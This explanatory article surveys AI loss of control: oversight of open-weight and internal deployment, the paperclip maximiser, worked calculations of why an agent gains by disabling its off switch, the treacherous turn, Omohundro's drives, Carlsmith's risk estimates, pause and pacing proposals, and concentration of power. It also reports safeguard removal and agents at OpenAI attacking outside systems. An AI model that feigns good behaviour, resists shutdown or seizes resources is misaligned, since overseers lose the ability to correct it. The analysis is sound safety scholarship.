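# Releasing very capable AI without oversight, and the argument that no single computer should hold such power

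## What is feared, and what "a single computer" can mean

The debate about very capable artificial intelligence (AI) involves two worries. One is that somebody will use an AI system more capable than people, and that nobody will then be able to check what it does or stop it. The other is that a single machine, AI system or owner will hold too much capability. The worries overlap, but either problem can occur without the other. For example, a dictator could command a perfectly obedient system, and ten carelessly built systems with ten different owners could all get out of control.

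The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine with a harmless goal and no limits.

### How a model becomes an agent

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions. During pre-training, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. This takes weeks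 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, such as helpful replies or computer code that works. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, skilled labour and compute (computing power).

Training produces a file of numbers that works, though nobody can read it. Aguirre compares trying to read it to discerning thoughts by peering inside a brain. Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by testing it, and tests miss things. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is already in use. Researchers use the term misalignment when a system pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend.

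Once a model's weights exist, the developer can copy the file and run it on as many chips as it can afford, and such copying is already routine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, points out that the hardware used to train a model can then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could take on unrelated tasks or work together on one. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The figures describe a system that Amodei expects, with hardware projected for about 2027, so they are a forecast from someone in the industry rather than a measurement.

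A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers turn it into an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps instead of only answering questions, by surrounding it with ordinary software called scaffolding. The model produces a command, for instance to open a web page or run a program. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as new input, and the model produces the next command. With a memory and a few tools, this loop can run for hours, and no person watches most of the steps.

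### Where the worry began

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce more than their makers put into them. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He saw speed as the larger problem, because people may work out why a machine does what it does only after it has finished, when it is too late to help. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know in time that something has gone wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, he argued, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the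 one they really want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) starts from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that retellings often drop this condition. Barrat also found biographical notes from 1998 in which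 Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

Good's machine would now be called a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. As of December 2026, no company has shown the public such a system, but AI has come much closer to it this year. In January, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI systems have since solved some of the most famous ones. AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, the activity Good's argument depends on.

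### Public release, open weights and internal use

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. Oversight here means people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. How hard oversight is depends heavily on who holds the system's weights and who may use them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems that a company keeps for itself to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Three points on that spectrum matter most.

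In an ordinary public release, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. The developer can log requests, filter them, cut off an abusive customer and withdraw the model. Users, journalists, researchers and competitors also notice faults. For oversight to work, the developer must actually monitor the model, independent testers must be able to examine it, and someone must have both the authority and the will to withdraw it. Even then, users can sometimes get past filters by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and a developer who sees the requests may know little about how the answers are used.

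In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained numbers, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that this cannot be reversed, whereas a company with a closed model can still open it later. The developer also stops seeing how people use the model. People who download it can train the safeguards away, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models modified for that purpose. Further training can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. The developer therefore has to make its own judgement before release, with a wider margin for error, and responsibility afterwards falls to the people who run the copies and to the authorities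 where they live.

The same framework also lists benefits of openness: outside researchers can check a developer's statements against the model itself, some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and publication spreads capability beyond a few rich companies and countries. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models, which is a reason to read the omission with some care, though Tse and colleagues promise to add the risk if evidence appears.

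Internal deployment is use inside the company that built the system, often before any public release or without one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used there first. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, so a system that can do their job is worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. The company may also prefer to keep the system hidden from its rivals. Part of this has already happened, as the leading companies have stronger models than those they have released.

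Inside the company, a system may also have fewer restraints and broader access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request, and systems with permission to change experimental code or start training runs. An employee may be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions. Outsiders cannot reliably find out which systems exist, what they can do or whether staff follow the safety rules. In the United States, nuclear inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing starts. Oversight of internal AI use would need similar arrangements. Stix and colleagues propose an internal board with power over deployment decisions, limits on which employees may use which system, tests for covert misbehaviour before internal use begins,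 and disclosure to selected government agencies.

The public's ability to examine an AI system is separate from anyone's ability to stop it. If a model's weights are open, anybody can examine it, but nobody can switch off every copy. If a company uses a model only internally, it can in principle stop the system within minutes, but the public may not know the system exists. A law that applies only at the moment of release would come too late for internal use, which happens before release. For open weights, it would have only one chance to work, because the copies can't all be withdrawn afterward.

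### A machine, a system or an owner

"No single computer should hold such power" can be read literally, as a warning against putting too much compute in one computer or data centre, but a building is a poor marker of where power lies because developers can spread the training or running of one model over several data centres. Some people do picture superintelligence as hardware. *OpenAI: Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It*, in the electronics magazine Elektor, describes one machine with more thinking power than all of humanity. The literal reading also has a precedent in the 1970s, when, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls in *All Watched Over* (2026), Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines in place of the giant computers of companies such as IBM. Barak observes that AI is now moving the other way, into ever larger data centres.

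"A single computer" may be better understood as a single AI system. A million copies of one model, running in twenty countries, are a single system in the sense that they share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If training has left a dangerous tendency in the model, every copy has it. But it isn't always clear what counts as the same system. Developers can fine-tune some copies for special tasks, and they can train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. A rule would have to specify whether the student is the same system or a new one.

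"A single computer" can also mean the company, government or person who commands the system, whatever it runs on. The fear about such an owner does not require misalignment. The system obeys its owner, who gains a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else. Amodei separates this danger from that of a system with its own aims. Barak draws the same distinction by asking whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself rules the "country of geniuses". Barak thinks neither should, and writes that "No one entity should be in charge". That includes an AI with good values, whose personality Barak does not accept as a substitute for democratic process.

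An example shows how much the readings of "a single computer" differ. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* illustrates a cap on AI with a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations per second for running a system. Suppose a legislature applies that limit to each data centre instead. A company could then legally run copies of the same model in twelve data centres, all under the same management, at 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second each. Together they would perform 1.08 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, almost eleven times the limit.

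The legislature now counts all copies of a model together. The company responds by training twelve different models, one for each site. No system exceeds the limit any more, but the owner commands as much computing power as before. So the legislature breaks the company into twelve independent firms. To save money, all twelve drop their own models and download the same open-weight one. The power of the single owner is gone, and a single system is back, with any hidden fault in it present at every site. (The rule about buildings is an invention for the sake of the example. Aguirre couples the proposed caps with reporting of the total compute that goes into training and running models.)

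These distinctions matter for the four positions that dominate the argument. Advocates of holding back say that nobody should deploy a system far more capable than people until its makers can show that they control it. They argue that even if the system's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, were harmless, power could be useful to it as an instrumental goal, a means to that end. Opponents of concentration say that no system and no owner should hold so much capability, however well either behaves. Others answer that a small number of closely supervised developers is safer, because wide distribution puts dangerous abilities within reach of more people who would misuse them. Sceptics say that the idea of a machine escaping its makers misdescribes what AI systems are, and that the dangers that deserve attention come from what people and institutions do with them.

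## The paperclip maximiser and the case for holding back

People who want to hold back very capable AI often explain why with the example of a machine that makes paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used this example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used it to illustrate his view that a superintelligence need not want roughly what intelligent people want, or resent its owners as a slave might. Its top goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to free itself, or its sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. He then used the example to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

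### From the goal to the harm

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, puts the machine in charge of a factory's production and gives the reasoning that the paper mostly skips. The machine's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so no number is enough and nothing else counts. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes the early stages. A machine of roughly human ability might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them. It would also work on its own intelligence, because a more intelligent machine could make more paperclips, and the factory's owner would probably be pleased with its work up to this point.

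Making more paperclips takes matter and energy, and people already use much of what is within reach. They would also switch a paperclip maximiser off if they saw where its plans led, and it could then make no more paperclips. If it resisted while it was still weak, it would probably lose. It can therefore make the most paperclips by behaving well until it is strong enough to resist successfully. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour at that point the "treacherous turn". If the machine has a decisive lead by then, it can carry out the rest of its plan even if people object.

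Bostrom argued in 2003 that a paperclip maximiser would not choose to change its goal, because an agent judges every option, including that one, by the goals it has at the time. If it made itself value poetry instead, it would leave fewer paperclips behind, so by its present standard the change would be a mistake. More intelligence would not help, because intelligence in this argument means skill at reaching goals. The 2014 book defends what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The machine might fully understand that people find its project worthless, but it would treat this as a fact useful for predicting what they will do.

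This story requires no malice from the machine or its designers, who meant well. In an entry titled *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sums up the danger to a person who meets such a machine: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

Retellings of the argument about goals usually omit a condition. Bostrom applied the argument to a superintelligence with a definite, explicitly stated set of goals and one clearly identified top goal. He doubted that it applied to people, whose desires compete and shift. He also recommended building machines with this goal structure, because a machine with a friendly top goal would then keep it. The industry instead built neural networks, whose weights don't explicitly state what the system is for, so determining whether such a system has a final goal at all requires evidence.

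Bostrom's 2003 paper concludes that the overall risk seemed smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected them to build it sooner or later, and thought it could help them survive other dangers, above all weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its risks and then those of superintelligence. The paperclip maximiser was originally an argument for taking care over a machine's goals. The case for waiting also depends on how hard it is to take that care and how long it takes.

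### Ten years of paperclips

A small calculation shows where the incentive to resist comes from. Suppose a machine makes 1 million paperclips a year for 10 years. At the start of each year there is a 10% chance that its owner switches it off for good, before it has made that year's paperclips. The chance that it is still running in the first year is 0.9, in the second 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. In millions, the expected total is

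0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>3</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 5.9.

If nobody can switch the machine off, it makes 10 million paperclips. A machine that ranks its options only by the expected number of paperclips will therefore disable the switch if it can do so with little lost production. It would even give up four years of production to do so, since the remaining six years yield 6 million. Nobody programmed it to want to survive, and it favours staying on only because that produces more paperclips.

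A natural fix is to limit the goal to "at least 1 million paperclips", with no credit for more. The machine then only has to get through the first year's risk, and it succeeds with probability 90% if the owner keeps the switch and 100% if not. Its incentive to remove the switch is smaller but still exists.

Suppose resistance is risky, so that an attempt to disable the switch either works or leads the owner to shut the machine down at once, with no paperclips made. The first machine gains from trying whenever its chance of success is above about 59%, because at that chance it expects about 5.9 million paperclips whether it resists or not. The machine with the modest goal gains only above 90%. Modest goals therefore weaken the incentive to resist and add some safety, particularly when a machine is unsure it would succeed.

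In this simple model, the modest machine also loses interest in the switch once it has its million paperclips. Bostrom replies in his book that a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has counted correctly. It can always raise the probability of success a little by making spare paperclips or building better instruments to check the count, and it would do so if nothing else mattered to it. The reply depends heavily on nothing else mattering, because a machine that attached even a small penalty to extra effort would stop.

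Designers could also penalise the machine for disabling the switch. In the original example, a penalty of 5 million paperclips would outweigh the gain of 4.1 million, so the machine would leave the switch alone. But the designers would have to describe everything that counts as disabling it. Otherwise, the machine could avoid the penalty by talking its owner out of using the switch or by starting a second factory elsewhere. Researchers have since proved general theorems about when power is useful to an agent, under assumptions that critics dispute.

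### A badly worded order, or a goal nobody chose

It is uncertain who thought of the paperclips first. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to the Extropians mailing list about a hostile AI devoted to making an infinite number of them. Bostrom presented the 2003 paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July, and it appeared on his website about a week later. Yudkowsky's message is earlier, but scholars write conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have had the idea first. Bostrom cites two works by Yudkowsky in the paper but credits nobody for the paperclips. In a podcast conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018), Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. Five years later he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message that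 he remembered writing.

The dispute matters because Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant different things by the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's version, programmers make a mistake in the goal and the machine pursues it faithfully. Researchers now call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the goal the developers specified is not what they want. Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was a failure of inner alignment, in which developers train a system towards one goal and the training produces a different one inside it. In this version, nobody mentions paperclips. The system develops a strange internal goal, and the most efficient way to satisfy it is to make a vast number of tiny molecules shaped a bit like paperclips. LessWrong has renamed its entry "squiggle maximizer" to avoid suggesting a factory machine that takes its orders too literally.

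One variant lies between the two. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on the problem, repeats an example that Yudkowsky published in 2008. In it, developers want people to be happy and use smiles as a stand-in for happiness. A powerful system whose final goal is more smiles could rearrange human faces, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. While the system is weak, making people happy is the easiest way to get smiles, so its developers see nothing wrong. Training has the same weakness because it rewards behaviour, and many different internal goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation that comes up during training. These goals lead to different behaviour only in new situations, for instance when the system has options it never had before.

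Better wording would greatly reduce the problem in Bostrom's version, and today's language models are good at working out what people mean by a loosely worded request. That progress doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's version, because a system can understand what its developers meant and still have been trained into pursuing something else. His version also fits the way companies now build AI, since nobody writes a goal into the machine. Its weakness is that it yields few specific predictions. The squiggles stand for any outcome that people would find worthless, and the argument needs a reason to think that trained systems acquire such all-consuming goals.

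### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had suggested a similar example with a nobler goal than making paperclips. A program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe his example in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In Bostrom's 2014 version, the machine converts the whole solar system into computing material, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

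This example is better than the paperclips in one respect, because its goal is finite. A machine that has found one proof needs no more of them, and all the harm comes from the means it uses to find it. The story therefore tests whether an agent with a limited goal might still seize unlimited resources, as the strong form of instrumental convergence implies.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude, without any machine taking over resources. Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed a day later that the steps were valid. According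 to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

If Minsky's story is read as a forecast, a machine able to help solve this problem would also seize the planet. The system that now has very high mathematical ability is a counterexample, because it has shown no sign of a drive to acquire computers and does not appear able to conquer anything. Mathematical ability can therefore come without the ability to take over.

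The proof is much weaker evidence about the thought experiment, which concerns a machine that has one final goal, pursues it without limit, lacks the means to reach it and is able to take them. None of those conditions clearly held for Claude, which was helping a person who chose the direction and was using computers that its owner had provided. One harmless success also doesn't show how AI agents behave when they cannot finish a task by permitted means. In July 2026, a large group of agents being tested at OpenAI faced such tasks and attacked outside computer systems.

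Nobody will read all of those 17 million lines, but people can trust the result because a small, well-understood program can check each step. Very few of the jobs that companies want AI to do come with such a checker. No program can confirm that a business strategy or a new training method has no unwelcome side effects.

### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, extended the argument from one imaginary machine to machines in general. It opens with a robot that plays chess. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. By a "drive" he meant a tendency, with no implied feeling or urge, that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

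Omohundro argues that a system that chooses the actions it expects to serve its goals best has reason to improve itself, since a better version would get more done. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it began, but poorer. It has reason to protect its goals from change. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Before the change, the agent would regard that prospect as a disaster and take precautions. The system also has reason to guard its measure of success, so that it doesn't just give itself a high score without achieving its goals. Finally, it has reason to stay in existence and to gather space, matter, energy and computing time.

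The argument depends most on the qualification "unless somebody explicitly counteracts it". Developers do counteract such tendencies, by training models to accept correction and by withholding access that a task does not require. A machine could therefore have drives in Omohundro's sense and still be safe, provided that the countermeasures work and keep working as capability grows. Omohundro showed what tendencies designers would have to counteract if they built a system that planned towards fixed goals, but his paper gives no way to estimate how likely failure is.

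### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make that estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

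| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
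| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, which Carlsmith revised to more than 10% in May 2022. Estimates from outside reviewers of the report ranged from below one in a million to above three in four, with the highest from Nate Soares of MIRI.

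The division into premises is more useful than the total. For example, a person can think the danger of AI is serious and still reject the third premise, on the ground that ordinary commercial pressure to build reliable products will also produce systems that stay within bounds. We can also see how the progress of the past few years affects the estimate. If we set the first two premises to certainty and keep Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the other four, the product is 9.9%, nearly double the original, without any new opinion about alignment. The other four numbers could change too. Systems that arrive in the 2020s leave less time for research than systems that arrive in 2060, but researchers also know more about them than anybody knew in 2021.

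Soares objected to the method itself, because a long chain of "and then" steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and if disaster can arrive by many routes, a single chain counts only one of them. The opposite objection is at least as strong. Each conditional probability is a judgement with very little data behind it, and reporting the product to a decimal place makes it look better founded than it is.

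Advocates of holding back argue that even the low figures matter, since regulators do not license a reactor whose builders put the chance of a catastrophic meltdown at 5%. They ask developers to show that disaster is very unlikely before going ahead, because a failure at the fifth premise would leave nobody able to learn from it. Their argument does not require them to show that disaster is likely.

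### What it would take to show control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and author of a widely used AI textbook, argues that the field defines success wrongly. *Human Compatible* (2019) calls this definition the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. The machine may then do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Nearly any fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is switched off. Russell instead wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

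*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues, shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it acts, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off when the action is bad, the expected value is 7, so by its own estimate the robot does best to leave the switch working. But a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing from the switch, and does better without it if the owner sometimes presses it by mistake. The safety therefore depends on the robot remaining uncertain and the owner judging tolerably well.

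Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, would rather avoid building agents at this level of ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, with probabilities attached, and has no goals to pursue in the world. Such a system could speed up research. It could also act as a safeguard on an AI agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking any action whose probability of harm is above a set limit. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to work on this. The approach faces a commercial difficulty, because companies earn money from agents that do things, and a technical one, because ordinary scaffolding can turn a system that answers questions well into one that acts on the answers.

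AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies that train a system cannot choose the goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but contain no energy, and no one could have predicted sucralose from what natural selection rewarded. Engineers in other fields correct such surprises by trial and error, but if the first test of an AI able to defeat its makers fails, no one will survive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

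The certainty in the title is hard to justify. The sweetener example shows that training can produce surprising preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that those preferences would be hostile to everything people care about, since most people who eat sucralose still look after their children. Developers can also examine and retrain a model many times before it becomes dangerous, whereas evolution has no foresight. The point about testing still holds. Nobody can safely test whether a system would refrain from taking power once it could, and the best substitute is evidence from weaker systems, which may not apply to stronger ones. Russell, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares share that worry even where they disagree about the remedy.

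### What advocates now ask for

The shortest demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the AI researcher and Nobel physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 100,000 others. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Still, it puts the burden of proof on developers and covers development as well as release. It does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or what evidence could create one while building superintelligence is prohibited.

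Nearly a year later, the head of a leading AI company made a weaker and more detailed request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the July incident at OpenAI had shown misalignment that would have been catastrophic in more capable agents. Amodei feared that in as little as 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

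The plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices, training methods and finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which matters especially for internal deployment because the evaluators would see systems that the public does not know about.

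Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting. Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, arguing that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time because the models of that period could not act as agents or seriously deceive anyone. Today's models can, which makes them worth studying, and Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This argument gives a delay a real purpose, but it also makes the benefit depend on what companies do with the time.

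The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI could not take over all the work of improving AI, and would pace progress more generally. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the belief that safe development is possible, so the two sides disagree less about whether caution is needed than about whether any amount of care would be enough with present methods.

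In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill called *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, it would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor leading systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting round a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

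The scope of the permanent ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. This second test describes the danger that Bostrom and Carlsmith had in mind, but the first is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to vastly outperform the best human minds in practically every field. Some systems already in use might meet the first test, depending on how a court read "broad range". If so, the ban would reach well beyond the imagined machines that motivate it.

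Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who expects the present course to end in "existential catastrophe". But the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (Fortune, 2026). An international version would be harder to enforce, partly because it is unclear whether governments could cap the computing power that very capable AI needs.

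Dave Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism of Amodei's proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. There is some basis for suspecting a commercial motive, since Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

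## The case against power in a single system or owner

Even if Russell, Bengio or somebody else succeeds, and a superintelligence does exactly what its owner tells it to do, the owner still chooses the orders and everybody else has to live with the results. People who oppose concentration think this could turn out as badly as an AI with aims of its own. In their view, better engineering would not help, because the danger comes from how much power is in one place. Some of their arguments concern a single AI system and others a single owner, but hardly any concern a single computer.

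### One flaw everywhere at once

A single point of failure is a component that can bring down everything that relies on it. On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The computers belonged to thousands of separate organisations, but they all ran the same program. Hospitals, banks and power grids that relied on one AI model would likewise share any flaw in it, and the flaw might be harder to spot than a crash because the model could keep running while making bad decisions.

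Splitting the work among several systems changes the pattern of failures more than it changes the average damage. Suppose a country relies on one system that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If it instead uses twelve different systems, each with a twelfth of the work and the same 1% chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails rises to 11.4% (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>). The chance that all twelve fail in the same year drops to 10<sup>−24</sup>. The expected loss is the same in both cases if damage is proportional to the work affected. The argument for splitting therefore depends on a total failure being far more than twelve times as bad as the failure of one system. That is plausible, since the other eleven systems could help with the recovery. The argument also depends on the failures being independent, which is doubtful when developers train their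 models in similar ways.

This argument is strongest against a single system. It is weak against a single machine, because a second data centre can take over from the first. It also applies in part to a single owner with twelve different models, because one security department guards all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably got into their systems already and could take whatever it really wanted. An intruder with that much access could copy all twelve models in one break-in.

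### Nobody strong enough to check it

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. People already need it to find and fix software flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them, and auditors may need it to catch fraud in more records than any human team could read. This works as long as the defenders' systems are about as good as the attackers'. When Cotra wrote in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capability for about two years.

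A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI takes over the work of improving AI. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Competitors' systems, courts and regulators might then be useless as a defence against the leading system. If that system were Claude, as in Cotra's example, the world would have to rely on Claude itself for protection.

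In *The Federalist* in 1788, James Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He proposed to prevent the concentration of power in government by giving each branch both the means and a motive to resist the others. With AI, a second system can provide the means to find a hidden flaw in the first, even if one company owns both, but only a different owner is likely to have a motive to disclose it.

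Rivals do not always check each other, however. Cotra points out that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even with different goals. Keeping several companies about equally capable would also be hard, and a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety work. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell to anyone whatever models they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. The second requirement would include internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the models otherwise. An outside body would have to verify that companies met both requirements.

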